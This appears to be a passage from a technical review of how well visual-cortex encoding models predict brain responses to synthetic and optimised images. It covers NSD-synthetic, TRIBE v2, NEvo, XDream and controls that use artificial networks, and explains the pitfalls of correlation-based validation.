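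The size of the loss depended on the class. With a vision transformer as the backbone, the corrected r² averaged 40% for the manipulated scenes, about the same as for ordinary photographs, but only 13% for the spiral gratings. Classes whose brain responses differed more from those to the training photographs tended to have lower scores, though the correlation was modest (rank correlation −0.36).

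Gifford and colleagues also checked whether the difference in scores between photographs and synthetic images came from using a separate scanning session. Training and testing on separate sessions lowered the score on photographs by 6.5 percentage points and barely changed the score on synthetic images. The gap remained, but the usual test had inflated accuracy on photographs, even though the test photographs were new.

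Encoders that performed similarly on photographs differed more on the synthetic images. On photographs, AlexNet was better in early areas and the vision transformer in higher ones, by at most 10 percentage points. On synthetic images, the transformer was better in both, by up to 25 points. A second comparison used two ResNet50 networks, one trained to name objects and the other, MoCo, trained without labels to match altered versions of the same picture. On photographs, each was better in some areas, by up to 5 points, while on synthetic images MoCo was better in both early and higher areas, by up to 10.

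MoCo's training included greyscale and blurred pictures, and Gifford and colleagues suggest that it may have an advantage because these pictures resemble the synthetic images. The advantage therefore does not by itself show that MoCo is closer to the brain.

NSD-synthetic has two limitations as a test for optimised images. Most of its stimuli are simple patterns that drive early areas well and higher areas weakly, so it is a better test of V1 to V4 encoders than of FFA encoders. Also, nobody chose the images by searching for high predictions, so they don't test the directions gradient ascent would follow.

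### Optimised images and their neighbours

Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, tested encoders on optimised images. They used V4 recordings from three macaques that had viewed naturalistic images (rendered objects on natural backgrounds) and synthetic ones (abstract patterns from an image-synthesis procedure). They fitted the encoders to the naturalistic images and kept only recording sites with reliable responses. With a ResNet50 backbone, the correlation exceeded 0.6 at 85% of sites for new naturalistic images, but at only 38% of sites for synthetic images. It was below 0.4 at 40% of sites for synthetic images and at none for naturalistic images. Other V4 encoders have predicted responses to photographs and optimised images about equally well, so the gap isn't inevitable.

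Ren and Bashivan then fitted the readout to the synthetic images instead. It predicted responses to new synthetic images better than before, but almost none of this accuracy carried over to naturalistic images. The backbone's features could therefore account for much of the response to either kind of image, but with different weights for each. One would expect this if features that appear together in one set of images appear separately in the other.

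Ren and Bashivan found that encoders whose scores for the same site differed by no more than 2% often made widely different predictions for individual images. Searching for the image with the highest predicted response could therefore lead to a different image with each encoder. Equally accurate encoders can also differ in how well their images control a neuron, and Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, regards control across the full range of responses as an essential criterion for a digital twin.

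A correlation can't be computed from a single optimised image, because it provides only one measurement. Showing the images produced during optimisation, from the weak starting images to the final one, tests whether the real response rises as the model predicts. A neuron's recorded responses can also guide the optimisation in place of a model. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, showed macaques batches of generated images, each for a tenth of a second, and an evolutionary algorithm used the recorded firing rates to choose the next batch. With one of their two generators, 74% of searches ended in a clear rise in firing. Each successful search supplies images that evoke weak, intermediate and strong responses from the same neuron.

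Wang and Ponce reported in a 2025 Vision Sciences Society abstract that encoders fitted to such images could predict graded responses to held-out generated images. R² was often worse with randomly chosen photographs, which often cover only part of a neuron's range.

This is a good reason to include images that evoke strong responses in the fit, but the held-out images came from the same kind of search as the training images. Successive batches can be very similar, so a random split may leave an image much like each test image in the training set. Fitting to the early batches and predicting the late ones would be a harder test, and closer to what a model must do to predict the response to an optimised image.

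### What the range of responses does to a correlation

Suppose a model's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 5 spikes per second and are unrelated to its predictions. If the predictions have a standard deviation of s across the test images, the correlation with the true responses is s/√(s² + 25). This correlation is 0.89 for images with s = 10 but 0.45 for images with s = 2.5, even though the model and the size of its errors are the same.

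Noise adds to this effect, because a narrow range means a small S and so a lower noise ceiling. If the noise also has a standard deviation of 5 and each image is shown four times, the ceiling on r² is 0.94 when the true responses have a standard deviation of 10, and 0.5 when they have one of 2.5. Dividing by the ceiling corrects for the noise but doesn't undo the first effect.

A low correlation on photographs may mean that they hardly changed the neuron's response. The same problem arises with a set of final optimised images that all drive a neuron close to its maximum. In both cases, the responses vary little, so even a good model can score badly.

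A wide range of responses can make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose 50 images from the start of an optimisation path evoke 10 spikes per second on average and 50 from the end evoke 40, with a standard deviation of 5 within each group. A model that predicts 10 for every early image and 40 for every late one has a correlation of 0.95, although it can't rank the late images. Some of the advantage that Wang and Ponce report could arise in this way. Computing the correlation within the late images and reporting the error in spikes per second would show how much.

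### Which claims a high correlation supports

A high correlation is good evidence that a photograph like those in the training set will drive the neuron if the model predicts a strong response. It is much weaker evidence about a synthesised image. As the example with two correlated features showed, a model can reach a correlation of 0.99 on photographs even when the image it predicts to be best contains an irrelevant feature. Accuracy on photographs therefore makes it plausible that the synthesised image drives the neuron, but it can't establish that the image does so more strongly than natural images, that it is the best possible image, or that each visible feature in it matters.

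Accuracy on unusual images strengthens the case that a synthesised image will evoke the predicted response, especially if the test images are about as far from the training set as the synthesised one. It can also help show which features drive a response. For example, a line drawing keeps the contours of a scene but removes its shading, so an encoder that relied on shading to predict a response to contours would probably make errors there. This evidence covers only the features that the test images separate.

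Researchers can tell whether an optimised image drives a neuron by recording the neuron's response to it, so they don't need a correlation for that. High prediction accuracy on similar images adds evidence about which changes to the image matter, provided those images differ in one feature at a time.

Showing that an optimised image evokes a stronger response than photographs requires measured responses to both, because correlations between predicted and measured responses within each group can be misleading. Suppose three photographs have predicted responses of 20, 30 and 40 and evoke exactly those responses, while three optimised images have predicted responses of 60, 70 and 80 but evoke 15, 25 and 35. The correlation is 1 within each group but 0.09 across all six images, and a photograph evokes the strongest response.

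A correlation on held-out images cannot show that an optimised image is the best possible stimulus for a neuron. Accurate predictions for small changes in every direction around the final image suggest at most that it lies near a local peak of the neuron's response.

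## Computer-only checks: known selectivity, second encoders and simulated verification

Recording the brain's response to a new image takes time and expensive equipment, so many researchers judge optimised images by computer alone. Some check whether an image optimised for a face area contains a face. Others score the image with an encoding model, either the one that produced it or a second one. These checks can expose a bad encoder without new recordings, but an image can pass them for reasons unrelated to the brain.

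### Images from TRIBE v2 for seven regions

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Stuart Bladon and Brinnae Bent compared images optimised using TRIBE v2 with the known preferences of seven visual areas. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues trained the model at Meta on about 450 hours of fMRI from 25 people who watched videos or listened to speech (*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, 2026). Its visual features come from V-JEPA 2, a network pretrained on video, and another trained network uses them to predict responses at about 20,000 points on the surface of the cortex.

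Bladon and Bent optimised a still grey picture, which they fed to the encoder as 64 identical frames without sound or text. For each region, they minimised

L = −ȳ(target) + β ȳ(rest) + λ‖S‖²

where ȳ(target) is the average predicted response in the region, ȳ(rest) is the average over the rest of the cortex, and S is the picture's Fourier spectrum, which lists the strengths of the waves that make it up. They set β to 1 and λ to 0.001.

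The second term is included because TRIBE v2's predictions for nearby regions tend to rise and fall together, so maximising the prediction for one region alone gives a picture that raises it for many. The third term discourages fine texture, and Bladon and Bent set λ to the lowest value at which they could see this effect. They ran 3,000 steps from each of five random starting points per region, with the same settings throughout, which gave 35 pictures.

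The V1 pictures are dense with small edges and swirls. The patterns grow larger and more organised through V2 and V3 to V4, where the curves are two to three times the scale of those for V1. All five pictures for the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to motion, show sharp radial or diagonal streaks. The FFA pictures contain eye-like shapes, nose ridges and outlines of mouths and jaws. The PPA pictures show parallel straight lines, which Bladon and Bent decline to call scenes or buildings.

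The search used no generative network, so the facial features can't have come from a generator trained on pictures of faces. The backbone, the fitted part of the encoder or the training videos could still have introduced misleading features.

### Warning signs in the scores

The best picture for the FFA has a predicted response of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a portrait photograph, 0.039 for a line drawing of a face and −0.020 for random noise. The units are roughly standard deviations from the average response, so the ratio of about four to one between the best picture and the portrait depends on where zero lies. Measured from the noise baseline, the ratio is 3.6.

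A larger problem is that the one portrait Bladon and Bent tried seems to have been a weak baseline. The pictures made for MT, V4 and V3, rather than for the FFA, have predicted FFA responses of 0.152, 0.144 and 0.123. TRIBE v2 therefore predicts that a pattern of streaks drives the face area almost twice as strongly as a real face. Either this portrait was a poor example or the encoder underestimates the response to still, grey faces.

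Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026) report in *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* that, for an ordinary colour video with sound, the middle 95% of TRIBE v2's predictions ran from about −0.35 to 0.54. That range isn't specific to the FFA, but it suggests that 0.339 is not an extraordinary value. They also note that silent still images are unlike the material the encoder was trained on. Unlike a photograph, an optimised picture can be adjusted to suit this format.

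The pictures are also less specific to their regions than their labels suggest. The one for V3 has a higher predicted response in V4 (0.251) than in V3 itself (0.179). The one for V2 is likewise predicted to drive V1 (0.158) more than V2 (0.138), and slightly more than V1's own picture does (0.155). Neighbouring visual areas share preferences, so some overlap is expected, but the loss function also does little to prevent it. V4 has 180 of the roughly 20,000 points on the cortex, so a predicted response of 0.251 there adds only about 0.002 to the penalty.

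Bladon and Bent also penalised V4 and MT responses during the search for an FFA picture. The predicted MT response fell from 0.19 to 0.05, and the predicted FFA response fell from 0.339 to 0.289. So part of the original picture's score came from features that also drive MT.

Allowing colour raised the FFA score only from 0.339 to 0.343, but it changed the picture a good deal. A face is still recognisable under a pink and teal overlay of fine texture. Bladon and Bent regard the texture as adversarial and preferred the grey version because they consider its score a more faithful measure of the response to a face. This is reasonable, but the nearly equal scores don't justify it. The choice depends on already knowing that the FFA responds to faces. A researcher studying a region whose preference was unknown couldn't choose between the pictures this way.

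The highest-scoring picture is also not the one that looks most like a face. Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five FFA panels in their main figure with the clearest face their method had ever produced, and they disclose this in the caption. They report facial features in all five runs, so the general finding doesn't depend on that panel, but the figure makes the search look more reliable at producing clear faces than it is. They recommend choosing representative pictures by eye, which gives a better illustration, but a picture's resemblance to a face isn't evidence if the picture was chosen for that resemblance.

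In a fairer test, people who don't know the targets would match each of the 35 original pictures to one of the seven regions. They would get about five right by guessing. Bladon and Bent leave tests with human observers to future work.

### What agreement with known selectivity proves

A face can appear in the FFA picture only if V-JEPA 2 computes features that respond to faces and the fitted part of TRIBE v2 connects those features to the FFA. V-JEPA 2 learns its features without brain recordings. A network trained on enough video of people will probably have features that respond to faces, whether or not the brain uses anything similar, and these features determine what the face in the picture looks like.

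The connection depends on the recordings. The same backbone and settings produced faces for the FFA and lines for the PPA, which would be unlikely if the encoder had mixed up the two regions. The FFA picture also lowers the predicted response in the PPA, to −0.147, and the PPA picture lowers the FFA's to −0.125. This is fairly good evidence that TRIBE v2 has learned roughly which region prefers what.

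Matching a region's known selectivity is poor evidence about the details of what it prefers. If the FFA responded only to eyes, an encoder that wrongly gave weight to noses and jaws as well would still produce a face and pass the check. A useful control would be to refit the encoder after shuffling which recordings go with which videos, then repeat the search. If faces still appeared for the FFA, they would have to come from the backbone.

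The test is also less strict when the expected result is less specific. Bladon and Bent argue that the streaks for MT reflect implied motion, noting that still pictures of moving things activate this area in people. But they also say that a still picture might have been expected to produce nothing for a motion area. Plain noise would therefore not have counted against the encoder. They describe the straight lines for the PPA as consistent with a preference for scenes but not strong evidence of one. The FFA result is more convincing because the absence of faces would have been a clear failure.

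d'Ascoli and colleagues checked TRIBE v2's knowledge of these regions more directly, by simulating the scans that researchers use to locate them. They gave the encoder images from an existing fMRI dataset, each flashed for one second every eight seconds, and calculated which parts of the cortex responded more to one category than to the others. The resulting maps correlated significantly with those measured in people. They picked out the FFA for faces, the PPA for places, the EBA for bodies and the visual word-form area for written characters.

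This is stronger evidence than an optimised picture that looks right, because it compares predictions with real responses and doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a picture. But it only tests whole categories of ordinary images. An encoder could get every category right and still be wrong about which parts of a face matter, or about how the FFA responds to a synthetic pattern.

Success with standard categories may not carry over to less familiar images. Nasirzadeh Orang and While tested TRIBE v2 on the charts from an earlier fMRI experiment that compared bubble charts with three-dimensional surface charts. The encoder correctly predicted which type would evoke the stronger response in 11 of 14 cortical clusters. Guessing would do at least that well about 3% of the time if the clusters were independent, which they probably aren't. Some of the errors may have occurred because participants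 were answering questions about the charts, while the encoder received only the pictures. But Nasirzadeh Orang and While doubt that this explains the wrong prediction in the left superior parietal lobule, an area associated with visual and spatial processing.

### Descriptions checked by the same digital twin

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, wanted to know whether words can capture what a single neuron prefers. They used digital twins of 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4, and worked in four steps:

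1. The digital twin predicts each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection widely used to train image classifiers.
2. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model that handles images and text, writes captions for the 15 photographs with the highest predictions and condenses them into a description of what the neuron prefers.
3. Imagen 4.0, an image generator, produces new images from the description.
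4. A search rotates, rescales and shifts each new image to raise the response that the digital twin predicts.

One V4 neuron, for example, was described as preferring a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like feature. For 96.1% of the V4 neurons, the best new image had a predicted response above the 95th percentile for photographs. When Lad and colleagues applied the same rotations, rescaling and shifts to random photographs, only 8.8% of the neurons reached that level. At the 99th percentile, the figures were 84.4% for the new images and zero for the altered photographs. Results for V1 were similar, and the figure at the 95th percentile was also 96.1%.

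The 95th percentile is not a very high threshold, since 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs exceed it. The 15 photographs behind each description come from the top 0.001%, and Lad and colleagues acknowledge that an image can pass their test and still fall well short of those 15 photographs. They also included only neurons whose measured responses the twin predicted with a correlation above 0.4, which was 52% of the recorded V4 population, so the neurons that passed make up about half of those recorded.

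Lad and colleagues discuss a further weakness in their procedure. Its photographs come from ImageNet, which overlaps heavily with the training data of Gemini, Imagen and the V4 twin's backbone. Features common in ImageNet are therefore easy to describe, easy to draw and easy for the twin to detect, which could inflate the success rate. They argue that shared bias can't be the whole explanation, because random ImageNet photographs rarely score highly on the same twin. They accept that their results may not extend to other kinds of images.

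The reply shows that the descriptions contain specific information, but that information may be specific to the twin rather than the neuron. Suppose a neuron responds to any glossy round shape, and its twin has wrongly learned to respond only to eyes. The top 15 photographs will show eyes, the description will mention eyes, Imagen will draw eyes, and the twin will give the drawings a high score. Random photographs will still score poorly. The success rate would be just as high as with a perfect twin, so it can't be used to check whether the twin matches the neuron.

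The procedure does test whether a short text preserves what drives the twin, and a text can fail that test. For V1 neurons with high baseline activity, Lad and colleagues also made images meant to suppress the response. Only 56.6% of these neurons had an image below the 5th percentile, compared with 23.5% for random photographs. In V4 the figure was 97.6%.

Detail can be lost even when the pass rate is high. Lad and colleagues measured how similar the neurons were to one another, first using predicted responses to the top photographs and then using predicted responses to the generated images. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.49 in V4 but only 0.25 in V1, although the same share of neurons passed the 95th-percentile test in both areas. A description such as "oriented edges" may be enough to drive a V1 neuron without distinguishing it from its neighbours.

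Lad and colleagues say that recording from animals is an essential next step. They trust the twins partly because of closed-loop experiments with similar models, which are better evidence about the neurons than the 96.1% figure.

### Videos made for an encoder

*NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) extended optimisation to two-second videos. Each candidate is a text prompt assembled from lists of options for features such as content, lighting and movement. A generator turns the prompt into a video, an encoder with V-JEPA 2 features predicts the target region's response, and an evolutionary algorithm recombines the prompts with the highest predicted responses. On average across regions, the final videos had higher predicted responses than 99.8% of natural videos and 95.8% of the videos researchers use to locate these regions.

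All of these predictions come from the encoder that guided the search. Tang and colleagues didn't scan anyone watching the videos, and they say such an experiment is needed. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of people to rate the content of the videos. It rated each video five times, which measures how consistent its ratings are but not whether a person would agree with them.

Tang and colleagues report that the videos recover the known preferences of several regions, such as faces for the FFA and scenes for the PPA. But in this part of the study, they had limited each search to the categories of options that broadly matched the region's known preference, which partly determined the result.

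They lifted that restriction when they searched along a path from V1 towards the front of the superior temporal sulcus, a region involved in social perception. The videos changed from repeated textures near V1 to moving bodies, then to coordinated actions such as dancing, and finally to face-to-face contact. This result is more informative about the encoder, because every location had the same 614 options for image content. The list still reflects what the researchers thought might matter, with categories for faces, bodies and social cues. The search can't find a preference for something the list and the generator don't cover.

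In a further experiment, Tang and colleagues started from the same picture of two stacked plasticine discs each time and optimised only the movement. In the most successful videos for the posterior superior temporal sulcus, the discs gained face-like features and made coordinated movements, although the prompts forbade human-like figures. The videos for MT contained more motion and less social content. Since both searches used the same starting picture and generator, the contrast must come from what the encoder predicts for each region.

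Predicted responses were also generally higher for videos generated at a higher resolution, even though Tang and colleagues converted all the videos to the same size and format before scoring. The encoder may be responding to real improvements in the content or to traces of the generation process, and we can't tell which from its predictions alone.

### Scoring with a second encoder

A second encoder can reveal some errors that the first one can't. Suppose the two encoders predict f + e₁ and f + e₂, where f is the true response and e₁ and e₂ are their errors. An image chosen to maximise the first prediction will tend to have a large e₁. If the errors are unrelated, e₂ will not tend to be large as well, and the second prediction will be right on average.

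If the two encoders' errors are equally large in general and correlate at c, the second encoder's expected error for the selected image is c times the first's. In the earlier example with 5,000 images, the top prediction was 6.1 and the expected true response was 2.2, so the error was 3.9. A second encoder with unrelated errors would predict 2.2 on average. With c = 0.5 it would predict 4.2, and with c = 0.9 it would predict 5.7, which looks like confirmation even though most of it is shared error.

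Researchers can estimate c on photographs by comparing both encoders' predictions with recordings, but c may be quite different for synthesised images. The check is therefore more informative when the second score is low. A low score is a clear sign that at least one encoder is wrong, and small perturbations computed for one encoder can fail to affect another. A high score is good evidence only if the two encoders have little in common.

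TRIBE v2, for example, is not a fully independent check on the NEvo videos. It and the NEvo encoder both use versions of V-JEPA 2, and both were trained partly on BOLD Moments, a set of fMRI responses to short videos. If V-JEPA 2 responds to some artefact of generated video, both encoders could give high scores to videos that contain it.

In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated images with features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. They scored the images with an encoder built on a different backbone, DINO, which learned from pictures without labels. The predicted response for the FFA rose by 0.89 standard deviations.

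The check could also reject images. Zhao and colleagues applied it to images from an earlier CLIP-based method, BrainACTIV, for seven brain regions. When the images were meant to raise a region's response, the DINO encoder predicted a rise in all seven. When they were meant to lower it, the encoder still predicted a rise in four. A score from the CLIP features alone might have missed this failure.

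But both encoders had learned from the Natural Scenes Dataset. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) likewise used one backbone to guide the search and another to check the images, and fitted both encoders to the same person's scans. They point out that indoor settings such as kitchens and bathrooms dominate this dataset. Cupboards and enclosed spaces may therefore appear together so often that encoders with different backbones get the PPA's preference wrong in the same way.

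### Scoring with another person's encoder

Prince, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting visual population codes with brain-guided feature accentuation*, fitted encoders with the same backbone to two participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset, using 500 photographs specific to each. They then altered 50 other photographs to raise or lower the first person's predicted response in the FFA or PPA. The responses predicted for the second person consistently moved in the same direction.

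Checking the result with a second person's encoder guards against some errors from noisy recordings. If noise in the first person's scans had given an irrelevant feature a large weight, noise in the second person's scans would be unlikely to do the same. But the two encoders used the same AlexNet features and photographs from the same collection, so they could easily share errors that come from AlexNet or from features that appear together in the photographs.

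Some of the agreement also follows from the arithmetic. If an alteration changes the features by Δf, the two predictions change by Δf·β̂₁ and Δf·β̂₂, where β̂₁ and β̂₂ are the two people's weights. In the ideal case, the alteration moves the features exactly along the first person's weights, so that Δf = kβ̂₁ with k positive. The second prediction then changes by

k β̂₁·β̂₂

Prince and colleagues fitted the encoders with a method that allows no negative weights, so this product can't be negative. In the ideal case, the second prediction could never fall, whatever the second person's FFA responds to, but a real alteration only approximates this. Prince and colleagues call the agreement "relatively unsurprising", because the two people's FFA weights are correlated, and they treat the altered images as predictions to test in a scanner.

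In their final experiment, Prince and colleagues altered photographs to raise the PPA's response and lower that of the retrosplenial cortex (RSC). This was a harder test because both regions respond to scenes, and their weights correlated at 0.92 in the first person and 0.82 in the second. The alterations followed the difference between the first person's two sets of weights, which contains negative values, so the arithmetic no longer guaranteed that the second person's predictions would agree. On average, those predictions still moved in the intended direction in both regions, though the effect was small.

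## Artificial networks as test cases with a known answer

Scoring an optimised image with a second encoder only compares one prediction with another, and both may be wrong. Researchers can get a true answer by replacing the brain with an artificial neural network. They record the responses of some of its units to a few hundred photographs, fit an encoding model to those responses as if the units were neurons, and compute the image with the highest predicted response. They then pass that image through the network itself and read off the actual response without noise.

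When the target is an artificial network, the best possible image usually remains unknown, but researchers can measure the encoder's error on any image they choose. This test is easier than one on real neurons because the encoder's backbone and the target are both artificial networks, often trained on the same photographs. Success is therefore only mildly encouraging, but a method that fails is unlikely to do better on neurons.

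Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, replaced brain recordings with the responses of known networks, then tested whether the usual comparison methods, including linear encoding models, identified the right network. The success rate varied considerably and depended on factors unrelated to the network's architecture, such as the choice of images.

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports a similar problem in a simulated zebrafish whose visual circuit was known. An automated search guided by a language model found models with state-of-the-art accuracy on test data, but they failed on unfamiliar stimuli. Giving the search information about the circuit's structure was enough to steer it towards the true mechanism. Nobody has a wiring diagram that detailed for most of the human visual system.

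### Screening photographs for the FFA, PPA and EBA

Ratan Murty and colleagues used a network as a control in their study of the face, place and body areas. The claim that the FFA is selective for faces would be in doubt if the image that drives it most strongly turned out not to be a face. Researchers had tested only a tiny fraction of possible images, so they could easily have missed an exception. An encoder can search millions of images for one.

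The researchers compared 60 models and chose ResNet-50, a deep network trained to name objects, as the backbone. They fitted the readout to each area's average response to the 185 images. When they predicted one participant's responses to new images from the other participants' data, the correlation averaged 0.82. Ten academics with long experience of these areas also tried to predict the responses, and their predictions reached a correlation of 0.77.

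Much of that accuracy came from differences between categories. Within a single category, such as faces, the encoders' correlation fell to 0.39 and the experts' to 0.23. The smaller variation in responses within a category lowers the correlation by itself, but the encoders were clearly better at distinguishing faces from kitchens than at ranking faces by response.

The 3.5 million photographs came from three collections: ImageNet, a large set of places, and about 600,000 pictures of faces. Ratan Murty and colleagues looked through the 5,000 photographs with the highest predicted response in each area. Every one belonged to the expected category, with faces for the FFA, places for the PPA and bodies for the EBA. They also sampled 200 from the top 100,000 for each area and again found no exceptions.

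A collection containing only faces could have filled the top of the FFA's list, so the researchers removed the face and place collections and repeated the search for the FFA and PPA. The top 5,000 remaining photographs for the FFA all contained faces, and those for the PPA all contained places.

They then synthesised images with BigGAN, a generative network whose input includes a mixture of 1,000 object categories. After 30,000 steps of optimisation, the images were easily recognisable as the expected categories. This search covers images that are not in any existing collection, but only natural-looking ones.

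To find out which parts of a picture influenced the encoders' predictions, they applied 2,000 random masks to each picture and recorded how the predictions changed. Eyes and noses had the most influence on the FFA encoder, hands and torsos on the EBA encoder, and side walls and perspective cues on the PPA encoder. They present these results as hypotheses to test with brain measurements.

Ratan Murty and colleagues found that the encoders' top predictions were all faces, places and bodies. They had planned to scan people viewing any exceptions but found none, and they didn't scan anyone viewing the top photographs or the synthesised images. The study therefore doesn't show how strongly those pictures drive the brain, or whether any other picture would drive it more.

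### The control with AlexNet's face units

Researchers locate the FFA by its preference for faces, so perhaps an encoder fitted to any target chosen this way was bound to return faces.

Ratan Murty and colleagues tested this with AlexNet. They showed it still frames from the films they had used to locate the FFA, and selected units in its fifth convolutional layer that responded more to faces than to bodies, scenes and objects. They averaged these units' responses to the 185 images, fitted a ResNet-50 encoder to the averages and screened photographs as before. 85% of the top-predicted images were not faces, compared with none for the human FFA.

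The control shows that the result was not guaranteed. A target can pass the standard test for face selectivity even when the images with the highest responses predicted by its encoder are mostly not faces. Screening can therefore contradict a hypothesis about selectivity.

However, the 85% figure doesn't establish that the contradiction was correct. The AlexNet units may really respond more to those other images than to faces, or the encoder may have made mistakes after learning from only 185 pictures. Running the top images through AlexNet would show which explanation is right by giving the units' true responses.

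How strictly the face units were chosen also matters. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* applied a contrast between faces and other images to networks with random weights. On average, about 250 of the 43,264 units in the fifth convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces, compared with about 22 expected by chance. Because untrained units can show this preference, the contrast is weak evidence that a unit is a face detector, and some of the units in the AlexNet control may have been poor candidates.

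Later studies chose units more carefully. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* looked for units whose preference held across several sets of images, as the FFA's does. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* required a face unit to respond much more strongly to faces than to each of five other kinds of image, using the same threshold as for the brain scans. As its title states, it still found a difference between networks and the brain. This makes it less likely that a loose choice of units alone explains the contrast between 85% and zero.

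The control tests whether screening can reveal that a target is less face-selective than it seemed. A harder case would be a target that responds strongly to almost all faces but even more strongly to one unusual pattern. If nothing like that pattern appeared among the 185 images, the readout would have little chance of learning about it, and every top prediction could still be a face. Researchers could measure how often the encoder misses such a pattern by testing it on network units known to prefer one.

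Earlier work gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (2024) describes a study in which optimised images strongly activated face-selective neurons, although people did not rate the images as face-like. This doesn't contradict the screening result, because the FFA's average response pools a huge number of neurons. But a search limited to photographs and BigGAN's pictures could easily miss such images. Ratan Murty and colleagues limit their claim to naturalistic images and warn that their encoders are unlikely to predict responses to abstract or symbolic pictures accurately.

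### XDream: searching without an encoder

Xiao and Kreiman (2020) used artificial networks to test their search method, XDream, rather than an encoder. Like Wang and Ponce's macaque searches, XDream uses the target's own responses to each batch of images to generate the next batch, so an encoder's errors can't affect the search.

One target was the output unit for goldfish in CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. After 500 batches of 20 images, XDream's best image produced an activation of 72.42. The best of 10,000 randomly chosen photographs reached 30.67, and the best of all 1.4 million in the collection, a picture of a goldfish, reached 40.55. The optimised image therefore activated the unit 79% more strongly than the best photograph. It would be feasible to run the same search on a real neuron, which would take 10,000 presentations, but not to show it all the photographs.

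Xiao and Kreiman tested 100 units in each of four layers of seven networks. In 26 of the 28 layers, all but the early layers of two networks, the optimised images significantly outperformed the best photograph in the collection. The generator might have had an advantage on CaffeNet because it had learned to reconstruct pictures from CaffeNet's features, but it also worked on other architectures and on a network trained to recognise places. A generator trained on photographs of places did about as well.

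Real neurons are noisy, so the researchers repeated some of the tests with random spike counts in place of exact activations, assuming that a good photograph would evoke about 20 spikes. The search still beat random photographs in four of the five layers tested, but not in CaffeNet's output layer. Even when a good photograph evoked only five spikes, in every layer tested except the deepest the search found images better than any photograph for about half of the units. Because the units were artificial, the researchers could score the final images by the units' true activation, which an experiment on neurons can only estimate.

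In most of these tests the true optimum was unknown, and the benchmark was the best photograph. For a few units, Xiao and Kreiman designed the preference themselves. One unit responded to a horizontal pattern in the centre of the image and a vertical pattern around it, and XDream's image showed this arrangement. This shows directly that the search can recover a preference, though a far simpler one than a preference for faces.

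For the same unit, searches from different starting points reached similar activations, with a standard deviation below 10%, but produced images that differed in their pixels. In CaffeNet's later layers, an image generated from a code halfway between two of these solutions activated the unit less than either one did. A unit can therefore have several separate peaks in its response, and the details of any one image may only reflect where the search began. Xiao and Kreiman also caution that even a varied set of optimal images doesn't fully characterise what a neuron does.

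### Dumbbells with arms

When researchers optimise an image for a unit of the network they are studying, the score at each step is the unit's true activation. The image may still mislead anyone who assumes that the unit's label correctly describes what it represents.

In *Inceptionism*, a well-known example, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from random noise and optimised images for the categories of an image classifier. They required only that the images have some of the statistics of natural ones, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. The images for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but with muscular arms attached.

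They suggested that the network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated can't produce an arm, so the arm must have come from the network. To find out how much the arm matters for ordinary photographs, one could compare the network's dumbbell scores for photographs of dumbbells with arms, dumbbells without arms, and arms alone.

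More recent networks show the same kind of association. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) visualised the three units in a late layer that contributed most to the category "pineapple". The images suggested that the category depended on units that detect groups of fruit. Many of the category's training photographs show pineapples among other fruit, and Görgün and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of overfitting.

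### Two kinds of spurious feature

A dumbbell doesn't need an arm, so an arm in a dumbbell picture is spurious in that sense. But if the arm raises the network's dumbbell score, the picture accurately shows a mistake in what the network learned.

An encoder can add another kind of mistake. Suppose someone fits an encoder to the dumbbell unit of a better network, one that ignores arms. As with eyes and hairlines, the encoder may still give weight to arms because they accompany dumbbells in the fitting photographs. Its optimised image will then show arms, even though the network does not use them.

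The two optimised images could look identical, so to tell the cases apart, researchers have to remove the arm and measure the change in both the real and predicted responses. If both fall, the system uses the feature, but if only the predicted response falls, only the encoder uses it.

No label defines what a brain area should respond to. If adding a hairline to a face really raised the FFA's response, the hairline would be part of the FFA's tuning and worth reporting, but if it raised only the encoder's prediction, it would be an artefact. The word "spurious" covers both cases, and researchers can easily miss the difference when they judge images by whether they look right.

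*Hybrid Neural Autoencoders for Stimulus Encoding in Visual and Other Sensory Neuroprostheses* (2022) gives a clear example of the second kind, from research on visual implants. A simulation computed what a patient would see for each pattern of electrical stimulation. The researchers trained a faster substitute, whose predictions on test data looked nearly identical to the simulation's output. They then used the substitute to train a network that chooses stimulation patterns.

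The network often chose patterns that produced a good result in the substitute but a drastically different one in the original simulation, where the optimum it had found did not exist. The researchers could see this because they could run the original. They call this an open problem for any method that trains through a substitute model.

When the original is a brain, it can be observed only through recordings. McNeal and Ratan Murty found indirect signs of the same problem in encoders of the FFA, PPA and EBA. Imperceptible changes to images that strongly shifted one encoder's predictions often had little effect on another, equally accurate encoder. When that happens, at least one encoder must be wrong about the brain area.

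### Predicting a unit's response to photographs

An image can drive a unit very strongly and still be a poor guide to how the unit responds to ordinary pictures. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured this with human participants. Each participant saw reference images for a unit of Inception-V1, a network trained on ImageNet, and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. (The "units" were whole feature maps, meaning one feature averaged over all positions in the image.)

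Participants chose correctly 82% of the time when the references were optimised images, compared with 50% for guessing. When the references were strongly activating photographs, they reached 92% and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. With just one reference image, they were correct 65% of the time for optimised images and 73% for photographs. People experienced with artificial networks did no better than lay participants, and choosing units known for their clear visualisations made no significant difference.

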